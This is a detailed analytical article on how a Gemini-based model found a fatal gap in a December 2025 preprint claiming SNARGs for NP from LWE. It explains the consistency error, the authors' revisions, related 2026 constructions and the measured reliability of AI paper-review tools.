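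The names are easy to confuse. Zhengzhong Jin and Abhishek Jain of Johns Hopkins University wrote *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, and Abhishek Jain also co-wrote *SNARGs for P from LWE*. Aayush Jain wrote neither paper.

Woodruff and colleagues report that the experts definitively confirmed the gap the model had found. The experts concluded that without perfect consistency, the reduction in the security proof fails and the main theorem does not hold.

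Jain and Jin also noted that the model had produced some "noise". Woodruff and colleagues explain this as "other, less relevant issues". As zkSecurity observes, this leaves open whether the review also contained false positives, meaning supposed errors that are not errors. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) had earlier reported, in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, that authors in the STOC feedback programme, which used the same approach, "filtered out the noise" and extracted the important and correct parts of the output, so "noise" there evidently included wrong claims. Jayaram and colleagues list false claims that a proof is incorrect among the problems that users of the tool reported most often. The SNARG review therefore probably contained some false claims too.

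The amount of noise affects who can use such a review. Jain and Jin could recognise the one objection that invalidated the theorem, but a reader without their training would have had no easy way to pick it out of the list, since all the objections were presumably written in the same confident tone.

#### Experts who knew the answer

Jain and Jin knew where the model's critique located the flaw and its argument that the flaw was fatal before they formed an opinion, so their check was not blind. For a blind test, Google could have given them the preprint alone, to see whether specialists find the gap without help and how long they need. It could also have mixed the model's critique with incorrect ones, to see whether specialists agree too readily with a well-written objection. There is no sign that anyone tried either test.

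Experts who know where to look may agree too quickly that the gap exists, but this matters less than it would in a medical trial, because other cryptographers can read the same passages and contradict them. Finding a gap in a long proof is hard, but checking a specific one mostly means reading the definition, the construction and the places where the security proof relies on the definition. Whether the gap is fatal is harder to judge, because a proof that fails as written is sometimes easy to repair. On that point, Guan and Yogev's own reaction is better evidence than any quick outside opinion.

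Woodruff and colleagues call the experts' review independent. However, Jain teaches at the university where Woodruff works, published a paper with him in 2024, and lists a 2022 Google Research Scholar award among his funding. He has also published with Jin and, in 2016, with Yogev. Such ties are normal in a small field, and Jain's connect him to both sides of the case, so they give little reason to suspect a favour to Google. A bigger limitation is that the only public account of the assessment is one paragraph written by others. It gives Jain and Jin a single joint opinion and leaves unclear whether they worked separately.

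### The authors concede

After the experts confirmed the gap, Google's side told Guan and Yogev, who agreed that it was a significant error. They then updated the preprint with a note in red warning readers of a gap in the proof of the main theorem.

They are also responsible for the correctness of Google's account of the case, because a footnote in Woodruff and colleagues' paper gives each section's contributors that responsibility. Woodruff, their co-author on the section, also contributed to the model variants Google used.

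The best evidence that the model was right is that Guan and Yogev conceded the error, and Guan announced that they did not know how to fix it. They knew the proof better than anyone and had a strong reason to look for a way around the objection, because conceding meant giving up a result the field had wanted for decades. They could have answered in a paragraph if the model had misread a definition, or posted a corrected proof if the gap had been easy to close.

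The concession is weaker evidence for the rest of the account. Once the proof had failed, the interests of Guan, Yogev and Google were no longer opposed. A subtle error is less embarrassing for the people who made it than an obvious one, and it makes the model that found it look better. None of the three co-authors stood to gain from reporting that the review was mostly noise or that the model needed many attempts. There's no reason to think they hid anything of the kind, but their statement that the proof had a fatal gap deserves much more trust than their description of the episode as a "powerful testament" to what language models can do.

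### What "missed by experts" can mean

zkSecurity introduces the case as one in which LLMs found "a bug in a cryptography paper that humans missed". The word "missed" suggests that people looked for the error and failed to see it. The only people who certainly had that chance are Guan and Yogev.

They count as experts. Yogev had co-written a book on building cryptographic proofs from hash functions and a 2021 paper on exact security bounds for Micali's SNARGs, the design the preprint adapts. In that sense the error got past specialists, but authors have trouble finding gaps in their own proofs because they tend to read what they meant to write.

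Everyone else probably had only about a week, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that checking dense proofs line by line can take a human reviewer days. They also write that even STOC referees rarely check proofs in full.

Jain's own list of publications shows how long such errors can last. He marks as faulty three of his papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of CRYPTO, a leading refereed conference. Two contain an amplification theorem with a bug that he and his co-authors do not know how to fix, and they have since proved only a weaker version. In the third, the proof of a claim about zero-knowledge is wrong, though other researchers later recovered the result with a different construction. It is therefore not surprising that a gap survived for a week in a preprint that no referee had seen. The model's achievement lies more in its speed, since it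 found the gap within days, while human readers might have needed weeks or, judging by Jain's list, much longer.

In the revision from early 2026, Guan and Yogev thank Ignacio Manzur and Zhengzhong Jin for their "meticulous feedback on an earlier draft". If they mean a draft from before 26 December, and if it already contained the faulty construction, then Jin had read the proof carefully without noticing the gap. "Missed by experts" would then be literally true of Jin, one of the two people who later confirmed the finding, and he would already have known the paper well when he read the model's critique. But the wording also fits another reading, in which the "earlier draft" is the December preprint itself and the thanks refer to Jin's check of the critique. In that case, no outside expert is known to have studied the proof closely before the model reviewed it.

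Guan and Yogev also thank Karthik C.S. and Dor Minzer for discussing the notion of shadow PCPs with them, Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan for discussing fully homomorphic encryption, Gal Arnon and Ariel Gabizon for feedback, and David Wu for pointing out missing citations. The conversations with Karthik and Minzer were the most closely related to the error, since the gap was in the construction of a shadow PCP. But discussing an idea with its inventors is very different from checking their construction line by line, and the acknowledgements don't show that any of these specialists had seen the faulty passage before the model flagged it.

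There is no record of any reader finding the gap independently. Guan and Yogev name no finder, human or AI, in their acknowledgements. zkSecurity names nobody who found the bug before the model did, and Woodruff and colleagues credit only the model. This is only weak evidence that nobody else noticed, because a cryptographer who spotted the problem in the last days of December would most likely have written to Guan and Yogev privately, and would have had no reason to publish it after Guan's announcement.

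## The error: perfect and statistical consistency

The definition required consistency for every choice of the shadow's random bits, but the construction had it only for most choices, a gap that Jain and Jin confirmed. In much of cryptography this would be harmless, because a failure that happens once in $2^{100}$ tries can be ignored. Here it invalidated the main theorem because of how the security proof used consistency.

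### Three requirements on a shadow

The shadow algorithm $F$ uses random bits $\gamma$ to compress a PCP string into a short digest $z$, and the decider $D$ predicts the verifier's decision from $z$ and the verifier's coins $\rho$. For a string $\tilde\Pi$ that a dishonest server may have made up, the digest is $z = F(x,\tilde\Pi;\gamma)$, and $D$ has to predict the decision $V^{\tilde\Pi}(x,\rho)$, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

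The phone checks the opened entries with the ordinary PCP verifier and never runs the decider $D$, which appears only in the security proof. The requirements on $F$ and $D$ therefore concern only false statements $x$, which a dishonest server would try to get accepted. In the revised version from early 2026, Guan and Yogev say that a PCP has "shadow soundness" if $F$ and $D$ meet three conditions for every such $x$.

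Correctness means that the prediction is nearly always right. For any string $\tilde\Pi$ and any coins $\rho$,

$$\Pr_{\gamma}\left[V^{\tilde\Pi}(x,\rho) \neq D(x,z,\rho)\right] \le \epsilon_c .$$

The probability is over $\gamma$ alone. For a given string and given coins, the decider may be wrong on a small fraction of the possible values of $\gamma$.

Sparsity means that no shadow makes the decider accept often. For every $z$ in the set of possible shadows,

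$$\Pr_{\rho}\left[D(x,z,\rho) = 1\right] \le \epsilon_s .$$

Repetition makes $\epsilon_s$ as small as one likes, just as it does for the PCP verifier's own error.

Consistency concerns two strings that look the same to the verifier. Let $Q$ be the set of places that the verifier reads on coins $\rho$. For every $\gamma$, every $\rho$ and every two strings with $\tilde\Pi[Q] = \tilde\Pi'[Q]$,

$$D(x,z,\rho) = D(x,z',\rho),$$

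where $z$ and $z'$ are the shadows of the two strings under the same $\gamma$. Suppose the verifier reads places 2 and 5 of a six-bit string. The strings 010110 and 110011 both have a 1 in each of those places, so they share a "local view", and the verifier must treat them alike. The shadow, however, may depend on all six bits, so the two strings can have different shadows. Consistency requires the decider to give the same answer on both.

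### Every choice or nearly every choice

Woodruff and colleagues call the December requirement, the third property in Definition 4.1, "perfect consistency". It had to hold for "every *single choice*" of the shadow's randomness. They report that the construction in Section 4.3 achieved only an imperfect form, which they also call statistical consistency: the shadows matched with high probability over $\gamma$, but there could be bad values of $\gamma$ for which they differed. In terms of the decider's answers, the weaker property is

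$$\Pr_{\gamma}\left[D(x,z,\rho) \neq D(x,z',\rho)\right] \le \delta$$

for some small $\delta$, whereas perfect consistency requires $\delta = 0$.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose $\gamma$ consists of 10 random bits, which gives it 1,024 possible values. If the shadows of two strings match on 1,023 of these values, they agree more than 99.9% of the time, but perfect consistency fails because they differ on the remaining one.

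The 99.9% figure also applies to only one pair of strings. Suppose 1,024 pairs each have exactly one bad value of $\gamma$, and no two share the same one. Each pair still agrees 99.9% of the time, but whichever value of $\gamma$ comes up is bad for one of the pairs. This matters when a dishonest server influences which pair the proof has to deal with.

Statistical consistency also adds no new requirement, since it follows from correctness. If two strings share a local view, the verifier makes the same decision on both. The decider can then give different answers only if at least one of its predictions is wrong, which happens for at most a fraction $2\epsilon_c$ of the values of $\gamma$. Consistency is a separate condition in the definition only because it covers every value of $\gamma$.

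#### Two wordings of the definition

According to Woodruff and colleagues, the December definition required any two valid proofs with a shared local view to have identical shadows. The revised version by Guan and Yogev requires only that the decider's answers agree. This is a weaker requirement, because identical shadows always produce the same answer when $D$ is deterministic, as it is here, but different shadows can also produce the same answer.

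The December wording, as Google's paper gives it, is probably a loose summary, because no useful shadow could satisfy it literally. Given any two strings, and two sets of coins that make the verifier read entirely different places, we can build a third string that matches the first where the verifier reads on one set of coins and the second where it reads on the other. The third string shares a local view with each of the first two, so its shadow would have to equal both of theirs. Every string would then have the same shadow for a given $\gamma$, and the decider could not tell a string that the verifier accepts from one that it rejects. Allowing a small failure probability doesn't help, since the failure probabilities of the two comparisons just add up.

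So unless the preprint had a more basic error that nobody has mentioned, the December definition compared something narrower than the shadows of all such strings. The most likely candidate is the decider's answers. The difference between "every" and "most" is the same under either wording, and the argument below uses the revised wording.

A randomized shadow could have bad values because a digest much shorter than the string has to mix entries from all over it. For a few values of $\gamma$, the entries outside the local view may change the decider's answer. Woodruff and colleagues do not describe the December construction in any more detail. In several places the revised version still calls the shadow function a "tree algorithm", which may be a leftover from December. If so, the original digest was perhaps built in layers, like the hashes in a Merkle tree.

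### The step that fails

The soundness proof uses sparsity and the correlation-intractable hash function to handle a server that cheats while the decider accepts on the hidden shadow $z$. It uses consistency for the other case, where the PCP verifier accepts but the decider rejects. Perfect consistency makes it possible to prove that the server can't cause such an error on purpose. This takes some work to prove, though it may seem obvious because the errors occur for few values of $\gamma$ and the server does not know $\gamma$.

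The revised version by Guan and Yogev spells out the argument. It keeps the December plan, so it also shows what a weaker form of consistency would do to it. The server has sent a commitment, the answers $a$ at the places $Q$, and evidence that opens them. The analyst then reasons as follows:

1. The commitment scheme guarantees that some string $\tilde\Pi$ has the shadow $z$ and contains the answers $a$ at the places $Q$. The analyst knows that this string exists but cannot compute it, because the commitment is far too short to determine it.
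2. The analyst therefore writes a stand-in, $\tilde\Pi'$, with the answers $a$ at the places $Q$ and one arbitrary symbol everywhere else.
3. The two strings share a local view. By consistency, the decider also rejects on the shadow of the stand-in.
4. The verifier accepts the stand-in, since it reads the same answers. The decider is therefore wrong about a string that the analyst has in hand. By correctness, at most $\epsilon_c \cdot 2^{r}$ values of $\gamma$ can cause this error, where $r$ is the number of bits in $\gamma$. The analyst lists them all by trying every value, and picks one at random.
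5. If the server cheats in this way with probability $p$, the analyst's pick equals the true $\gamma$ with probability at least $p/(\epsilon_c \cdot 2^{r})$. But the public parameters hide $\gamma$, so nobody can guess it with probability much above $2^{-r}$.

If $\zeta$ is the small advantage that an attacker can get from the public parameters, it follows that

$$p \le \epsilon_c + \epsilon_c \cdot 2^{r} \cdot \zeta .$$

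In the toy setting with 10 random bits, suppose the decider can be wrong on at most 4 of the 1,024 values. Then the analyst's pick is right with probability at least $p/4$. A guess can be right only about once in 1,024 tries, so $p$ is at most about 4 in 1,024, or 0.4%. In a real scheme, the bound would be negligible.

With statistical consistency, the argument fails at step 3. The setup fixes $\gamma$ before the server does anything, and the pair of strings depends on what the server then sends, so the true $\gamma$ may be one of the bad values for that pair. If it is, the decider rejects on $z$ but accepts on the shadow of the stand-in, and the true $\gamma$ is missing from the list in step 4. Listing the bad values for the pair instead would require the string $\tilde\Pi$, which exists only in principle. The analyst then can't use a server that cheats successfully to guess $\gamma$, so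 the server's success doesn't contradict any assumption about LWE.

In Woodruff and colleagues' shorter account, the proof assumed that, once the server had opened a commitment, the shadow underneath was "unique and well-defined". In the revised argument, this means that the opened entries determine the decider's answer, whatever the rest of the string contains. If they do, the verifier can accept a false statement only on the few coins that the shadow allows, apart from the rare wrong predictions that steps 4 and 5 limit. If they don't, the verifier may also accept on coins outside that small set, where the correlation-intractable hash function gives no protection.

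Making the bad values rarer is a natural first idea for a repair, but it would make $\gamma$ too long. For a PCP of a million bits, there are $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ ordered pairs of strings. To guarantee by simple counting that a random $\gamma$ is good for all of them at once, the bad values for each pair would have to be rarer than one in that number. If a pair has any bad values, $\gamma$ would then need more than two million bits. Listing its values in step 4 would take more than $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ steps, and LWE would have to withstand attackers of that size. This would require keys so long that the commitment would be longer than the PCP, and the argument would no longer be succinct.

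A cleverer repair might avoid this drawback, but Guan said at the time that she and Yogev did not know of one. The shadow in the revised version uses no random bits, so it has no bad values.

### Whether the gap allowed a forgery

Google's paper says that the proof fails and also describes a possible attack. Woodruff and colleagues write that statistical consistency "opened the door" to an adversary who finds bad randomness values and breaks the link between a proof and its shadow. They write that this adversary could forge a valid argument for a false statement.

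They do not show how. They give no forged argument and no example of a bad value with two strings whose shadows disagree on it, and no one else appears to have published either. The same paper reports a narrower verdict from Jain and Jin, that the reduction fails and the main theorem does not hold.

The route from a bad value to a forgery may also be less direct than the paper suggests. In the general plan, the server does not choose $\gamma$ and sees it only in encrypted form. The formal construction in the revised version by Guan and Yogev differs even more from Google's description. Its setup puts a dummy function that outputs only zeros in the commitment scheme. The security proof then replaces the dummy with the real shadow function, with its $\gamma$. This replacement is valid because nobody can tell from the public parameters which function they contain, so it hardly changes a cheating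 server's chance of success.

If the December construction had the same setup, a server attacking the actual scheme would have faced no shadow randomness. Bad values of $\gamma$ would have existed only in the imaginary experiment that the analyst uses to bound the server's chances. A dishonest server might still have had some way to succeed, perhaps one unrelated to shadows, and after step 3 failed no proof excluded it. Public evidence supports only the claim that the proof no longer rules out a forgery, not the stronger claim that an adversary could forge.

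### A broken proof, a false theorem and a broken system

The gap shows only that the preprint did not prove its main theorem. Woodruff and colleagues write that the theorem "does not hold", which a reader could take to mean that it is false.

Refuting it would take much more, and how much depends on the claim. If somebody forged arguments for Guan and Yogev's construction while LWE remained hard, the claim that the construction is sound would be false. The headline claim, that sub-exponential LWE is enough for a SNARG for NP, could still be true, because some other construction might work.

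The headline claim is probably true, but in a sense that has no practical value. Cryptographers can already build SNARGs for NP from indistinguishability obfuscation, and Jain, Lin and Sahai built obfuscation from four assumptions, one of which is LWE. If all four are correct, then SNARGs for NP exist, and the sentence "if LWE is hard, then SNARGs for NP exist" is true because its second half is true. Researchers want a derivation that uses only LWE, so that the SNARG would remain secure even if the other three assumptions were wrong.

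Specialists have continued to treat this as an open problem. Devadas and colleagues, in a paper posted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 3 January 2026, add a mathematical conjecture to LWE. In June, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, combined LWE with three other assumptions: another cryptographic assumption, a standard conjecture that randomness adds no real power to efficient algorithms, and a new assumption that certain lower bounds on the length of proofs are impossible to prove. Neither team would need the extra assumptions if it had a proof from LWE alone, but their results don't suggest that such a proof is impossible.

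A system can be broken even when the theory behind it is sound. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a bug that zkSecurity's AI auditing tool found in OpenVM, software that runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries handles pairings, an operation on elliptic curves that many cryptographic schemes use. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, which let a malicious prover pass off any false pairing equation as true. The tool produced a small working demonstration, people at zkSecurity confirmed that the bug was exploitable, and OpenVM's developers fixed it in version 1.6.0. The underlying proof system did not have this bug, so only programs that used the library were at risk.

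The December preprint described a construction on paper, and there is no sign that anyone had implemented it, so there was no software to patch. Blockchains use SNARKs with other designs, which do not involve PCP shadows. The gap is also not evidence against LWE, since the fault lay in the reasoning from LWE to the SNARG.

Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), who used AI to look for weaknesses in published schemes, make a similar distinction in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*. They report eight published constructions that fail at parameters or claims their designers stated, each with an exact example that anyone can check. In one of them, a commitment opens to every possible message. They list two further results separately because the fault was in an assumption or in the security accounting, and the constructions themselves did not break. The SNARG gap is more like those two, since it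 concerns what a proof had established and comes with no example of a successful attack.

*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in software security a machine can often test a suspected bug, for instance by making the program crash. There is no such test for a suspected flaw in a proof, so somebody has to reason through the assumptions, the reductions and the probability bounds. For the SNARG preprint, this meant checking whether step 3 needs every value of $\gamma$ and whether the construction provides it.

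## What became of the paper and of the open problem

Guan and Yogev first added the red note about the gap, and then stopped claiming that LWE alone is enough for a SNARG for NP. They rebuilt the paper around the parts of the argument that still worked. The archive's record lists eight revisions, the last dated 27 September 2026. In the main versions, $n$ is the size of the 3SAT formula:

| Version | Assumptions | Result |
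|---|---|---|
| December 2025, "SNARGs for NP from LWE" | Sub-exponential LWE | A SNARG for all of NP (claimed) |
| The same paper with the red note | Sub-exponential LWE | None for all of NP, since the main theorem's proof has a gap |
| Early February 2026, "SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model" | Sub-exponential iO and sub-exponential LWE | A non-adaptively sound SNARG for all of NP, with arguments of length about $\sqrt{n}$ |
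| 27 September 2026, "Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir" | LWE and a function vector commitment for all functions with polynomial-size circuits | A non-adaptively sound SNARG for all of NP |

All these versions share the archive number 2025/2328, so anyone who follows a link from late December now finds a different theorem. Guan and Yogev's current abstract does not mention the withdrawn claim, so readers must open the older versions to learn of it.

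### A shadow with no random bits

One possible repair was a randomized shadow with perfect consistency. In February, Guan and Yogev presented a shadow that uses no randomness. They start from a PCP whose verifier tosses only $r = \log n + O(\log\log n)$ coins. This gives $2^r$ possible outcomes, which is $n$ up to logarithmic factors, so a computer can try them all.

The new verifier divides the outcomes into consecutive blocks and picks one block at random. It accepts only if the old verifier would accept on every outcome in that block. The shadow is a list with one bit per block, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The decider looks up the bit for the chosen block.

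Suppose there are 16 outcomes in four blocks of four, and the old verifier would accept a dishonest server's string on outcomes 1 to 4, 6, 11 and 12. The first block is the only one where it would accept on every outcome, so the shadow is 1000. If the new verifier picks the third block, it rejects, and the decider finds that the third bit of the shadow is 0.

This shadow meets all three conditions. Correctness holds without error because the list records the verifier's actual decisions. Consistency holds because if two strings agree wherever the verifier reads for, for example, the third block, their shadows have the same third bit, even if the strings differ elsewhere. Sparsity holds because the old verifier accepts at most half of the outcomes on a false statement, and a block gets a 1 only if all its outcomes are accepting, so at most half of the blocks can get a 1.

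Since there are no random bits $\gamma$ that could be bad, the case in which the verifier accepts while the decider rejects cannot occur.

Using blocks makes the argument longer. If each block contains $B$ outcomes, the server has to open about $B$ times as many entries of the PCP, while the shadow has $2^r/B$ bits and the commitment grows with it. The best compromise between the two lengths is a $B$ of about $\sqrt{n}$, which fits the length that Guan and Yogev state, $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n}) \cdot \text{poly}(\lambda)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a formula of size one million, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, before the other factors. The argument is shorter than the witness once $n$ is large enough, but the stricter definition of succinctness allows it to grow only with the logarithm of the computation's size.

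Guan and Yogev argue that a shadow this short doesn't contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving 3SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. If a list of $\sqrt{n}$ bits could stand in for a proof, one could solve the problem much faster by trying all $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ lists. But nobody can tell from a list whether any PCP string produced it. A list of ones, written down without any string behind it, would look like the shadow of a perfect proof. The server therefore can't just send the phone a shadow, and the SNARG needs a commitment that ties the shadow to a string.

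### Why the repair needed obfuscation

To compute the new shadow, one has to run the old verifier on every outcome, which involves entries from all over the string. The commitment therefore has to bind a demanding function. For functions of this kind, the February version contains a commitment built from iO and LWE. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting them and which cryptographers can build from LWE. The commitment works as follows:

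1. The setup encrypts a description of the function $f$ and publishes the result. The decryption key is the trapdoor.
2. To commit to a string $\Pi$, the server evaluates the encrypted $f$ on $\Pi$. The output is an encryption of $f(\Pi)$, and this is the commitment.
3. To open some entries, the server reveals them with a short proof that some string contains these entries and leads to this commitment.
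4. Whoever holds the trapdoor decrypts the commitment and reads $f(\Pi)$.

A ciphertext decrypts to only one value, so each commitment determines one shadow. The encryption also hides which function the setup used. But the short proof in the third step is itself a SNARG for an NP statement, with the string $\Pi$ as the witness. This inner SNARG has to be adaptively sound, because a dishonest server chooses the commitment after seeing the public parameters. Guan and Yogev take it from earlier work, which builds it from sub-exponential iO and one-way functions.

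The February version builds its SNARG for NP from another SNARG for NP. The inner one is better by the usual measures, since its length depends only on the security parameter and its soundness is adaptive. Anyone who only wants a SNARG for NP would do better to use the inner one directly.

Guan and Yogev acknowledge that SNARGs from iO already existed. They value their construction because it follows Micali's design, with a concrete function as the Fiat–Shamir hash, and they call it the first secure instantiation of that design outside idealized models. They also describe constructing SNARGs for NP from well-studied assumptions, without iO or idealized models, as "a major open problem", which they had claimed to solve in December.

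The September abstract relies less on iO. Guan and Yogev now assume a suitable function vector commitment in the main result and add a "feasibility instantiation" from strong assumptions, presumably still iO. They also report shadow algorithms in NC, the class of functions that many processors can compute very quickly in parallel. This weakens the requirement on the commitment, since the general theorem from February requires it to bind only functions as complex as the shadow.

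Building such a commitment from sub-exponential LWE alone would recover the main claim made in December, at least for non-adaptive soundness and arguments of length about $\sqrt{n}$. Guan and Yogev therefore present the commitment as a concrete target for further work. It is a hard target because the February construction uses a SNARG for NP to tie the opened entries to the shadow, and a version from LWE needs another way to do this.

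### What survived of the December plan

The December plan remains as a general theorem. If 3SAT has a shadow PCP, and a function vector commitment can bind its shadow algorithm, then sub-exponential LWE gives a non-adaptively sound SNARG for 3SAT and hence for NP. The AI model's objection concerned a shadow that did not meet the definition, so it does not affect this theorem, which assumes a shadow that does.

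LWE enters this theorem through the correlation-intractable hash function. Researchers do not know how to build such functions from LWE for every sparse relation, so Guan and Yogev give theirs a special structure by repeating the PCP check $t$ times. A dishonest server then succeeds only if all $t$ sets of coins are bad at once, and the bad outputs of the hash function form a product

$$S_1 \times S_2 \times \cdots \times S_t .$$

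A 2021 construction handles products of this kind under LWE if each $S_i$ contains at most a fraction $\tau$ of the possible coins and $t > \lambda/(1-\tau)$. With $\tau = 1/2$ and a security parameter $\lambda = 128$, this requires more than 256 repetitions.

The paper also still contains a result about attacks on Micali's design. Bartusek and colleagues had shown in 2019 that, for one contrived commitment, the design is unsound with any Fiat–Shamir hash. If this had been extended to every commitment and every PCP, no proof of the design's security outside the random oracle model would have been possible. A single secure instantiation is enough to rule out such a universal attack, even if it is far too slow to use, as the paper's is. The result holds only if the iO and LWE assumptions do, because the instantiation's security depends on both.

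In February, Guan and Yogev made the stronger claim that any successful attack must rely on "specific, contrived choices" of the components. Their theorem shows that the choices must be specific, but not that they must be contrived. It proves that one unusual commitment, which contains a SNARG built from iO, is safe. This does not rule out an attack that works on every Merkle tree with an ordinary hash function, and Merkle trees are the natural choice. The September abstract claims only that no attack succeeds for every choice of components.

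### SNARGs for NP from LWE in 2026

The candidate that Devadas and colleagues posted in January is non-adaptively sound, assuming LWE (or another standard assumption, such as one about bilinear maps) and a conjecture about polynomials with real coefficients.

The conjecture concerns Nullstellensatz proofs. Such a proof shows that a polynomial $f$ follows from given polynomials $p_1, \dots, p_m$ by writing

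$$f = q_1 p_1 + \cdots + q_m p_m .$$

For instance, $x^2 - y^2$ follows from $x - y$, because it equals $(x+y)(x-y)$. Devadas and colleagues conjecture that in one concrete case there is a proof whose coefficients are not too large in total.

This conjecture is an unusual addition to a cryptographic assumption because it does not concern what attackers can compute. It is a mathematical statement that somebody could prove outright, which would leave LWE as the only assumption and so give a SNARG for NP from LWE. Refuting it would remove this argument for the candidate's security but would not by itself break the candidate. Hsieh and colleagues describe the conjecture as sufficient but not necessary, since the construction needs only a certain kind of PCP with a proof of correctness.

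The security proof by Devadas and colleagues avoids the Gentry–Wichs barrier by making non-black-box use of the cheating prover. The conjecture was still unproved in March 2026. The abstract of a talk, *On SNARGs for NP and Nullstellensatz Proofs*, lists the "current understanding" of it as a topic.

#### Security from what logicians cannot prove

Hsieh and colleagues took a different approach in a paper for STOC 2026. They start from a variant of the SNARG by Jin and colleagues, which is sound whenever a false statement has a short refutation in Extended Frege, a propositional proof system that allows abbreviations for long formulas.

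Suppose a dishonest server gets this SNARG's verifier to accept a false statement. The SNARG is known to be sound for statements that have a short refutation in Extended Frege, so this statement can't have one. The forgery is therefore a kind of certificate that a true formula, the one stating that no witness exists, has no short Extended Frege proof. The only way Hsieh and colleagues know to certify this for a given formula is to search through all possible short proofs, which takes exponential time.

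Their new assumption is, roughly, that no efficient method of certification can be proved reliable in APC₁, a weak theory of arithmetic. To apply it, they had to show that the SNARG's security proof can be carried out in APC₁, which takes about eighty pages. They conclude that either SNARGs for NP exist, given the other assumptions, or a challenge that the logician Alexander Razborov published in 2015 has a surprisingly simple answer. Razborov asked for a proof, based on any believable assumption about computation, that some formulas have no short proofs in systems such as Extended Frege.

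A related unprovability result, which Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1989 for a weaker theory, is some evidence for the new assumption. But the exact wording matters, because without the condition that the certificates be provably reliable, the assumption contradicts a standard conjecture about Extended Frege. Hsieh and colleagues also show that the assumption becomes false if the correctness of certain plausible encryption schemes and batch arguments is added to the axioms. Few people have had time to attack the assumption, whereas cryptographers have studied LWE for about two decades.

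The other cryptographic assumption in this work is SXDH, a Diffie–Hellman assumption about groups with bilinear maps. A large quantum computer would break it, so this SNARG lacks the expected quantum resistance that is one of the main attractions of a construction from LWE. Hsieh and colleagues chose SXDH because it gives batch arguments with a simpler security proof, which was easier to carry out in APC₁. They expect that LWE could replace SXDH with more work, but the LWE version would still need the unprovability assumption and the conjecture about randomness.

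LWE and SXDH need to hold only against polynomial-time attackers. This is an advantage over the constructions from iO, because known constructions of iO need sub-exponential security. The security reduction uses the attacker's code, so it too falls outside the barrier of Gentry and Wichs.

#### A paper whose title comes closer

Northeastern University's profile of Zhengzhong Jin, one of the two experts who confirmed the gap, also lists the STOC 2026 paper "SNARKs from LWE via Non-black-Box Reductions", by Jin, Mingqi Lu and Bo Peng. Read literally, the title goes beyond the December claim, since a SNARK also guarantees that the prover knows a witness. Neither the title nor the listing specifies which statements these SNARKs cover, what kind of soundness they have, or whether the proof needs a conjecture besides LWE, and any of these could determine whether the result is partial or a solution.

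There is reason to doubt that the paper settles the whole problem. Submissions to STOC 2026 closed in 2025, before Guan and Yogev posted their preprint. In its February 2026 account, which describes Jin's check of the gap, Google still treated a SNARG from LWE as the "holy grail". That would be odd if Jin and his co-authors already had a SNARK for all of NP from LWE alone. In June, Hsieh and colleagues still called the existence of SNARGs from standard assumptions such as LWE the "most pressing question" in the field. They wrote that, outside idealized models and knowledge assumptions, researchers knew how to build SNARGs for all of NP only from iO and related tools.

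These signs are indirect, and authors at the same conference may not learn of each other's results in time to cite them. The original goal was probably still open in June 2026, but the title of Jin, Lu and Peng's paper gives some reason to doubt it.

### Practical consequences

No public account mentions a deployed system that relied on the December preprint. The authors seem to have announced the bug within days, which left little time to build such a system. Systems already in use before December did not need a SNARG from LWE, so the error did not affect them.

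Users of these systems missed out on a better reason to trust them. A correct proof of the December theorem would have shown that one form of Micali's design is secure under an assumption that cryptographers already rely on. It would not have covered the systems in use, because they use different commitments and hash functions. The repaired construction does not cover them either, and nobody is likely to deploy it because obfuscation is so slow.

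The withdrawal mattered more to researchers, because anyone who had begun to build on a SNARG for NP from LWE in the last days of December had to go back to assuming iO, an idealized model or a new conjecture. The early warning probably kept that number small. Any larger proof that uses the current paper must also rely on its assumption about function vector commitments, and citing the paper by its original title would misstate what it proves.

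## How reliable AI reviewers are across many papers

In his February 2026 post for zkSecurity, Nicolas Mohnblatt asked whether the technique Google used to review the SNARG paper works reliably on a large sample of papers, and what its false-positive rate is. Google's account of the review leaves both questions open. The post also promotes zkSecurity's own AI auditing tool, so the firm gains if people trust AI review, but the questions are good ones. One success shows that a model can find a fatal gap in a specialist paper. Calculating a success rate would also require the reviews in which a model found nothing or objected to a correct proof, and people rarely write those up.

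Google does not appear to have published a test of the five-step prompt on many papers, so neither question can be answered directly. The best substitutes are a conference trial of a closely related tool, tests in which models look for errors the testers know about, and the track record of Aletheia's built-in verifier.

### What STOC authors thought of the feedback

Google ran the conference trial in November 2025, shortly before the submission deadline for STOC 2026. STOC's *Experimental Program* page offered authors optional feedback from an AI tool. The tool, now called the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the programme committee would not see the reviews. Each paper got one review, with a summary, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, often about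 particular lemmas, and a list of typos. Google aimed to deliver it within 24 hours.

By the end of the trial, more than 80% of the papers submitted by then had been opted in, according to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff. In a survey afterwards, 97% of respondents called the feedback helpful, 97% said they would use the tool again, 81% thought it had made their paper clearer, and 88% wanted access to it throughout their research. One author reported that the tool had found a critical bug that made a proof entirely incorrect and that the paper's authors had missed for months.

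Jayaram and colleagues later published a fuller table based on 124 STOC responses. Only 55.8% of respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded, meaning factual, and only 11.6% said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

These figures show why satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 41% of respondents would use the tool again even though they did not find its feedback mostly grounded. This is reasonable for an author, who can often dismiss a wrong objection quickly and gains a lot from one real bug found before the deadline. But a referee who doesn't know the proof would have to work through each wrong objection.

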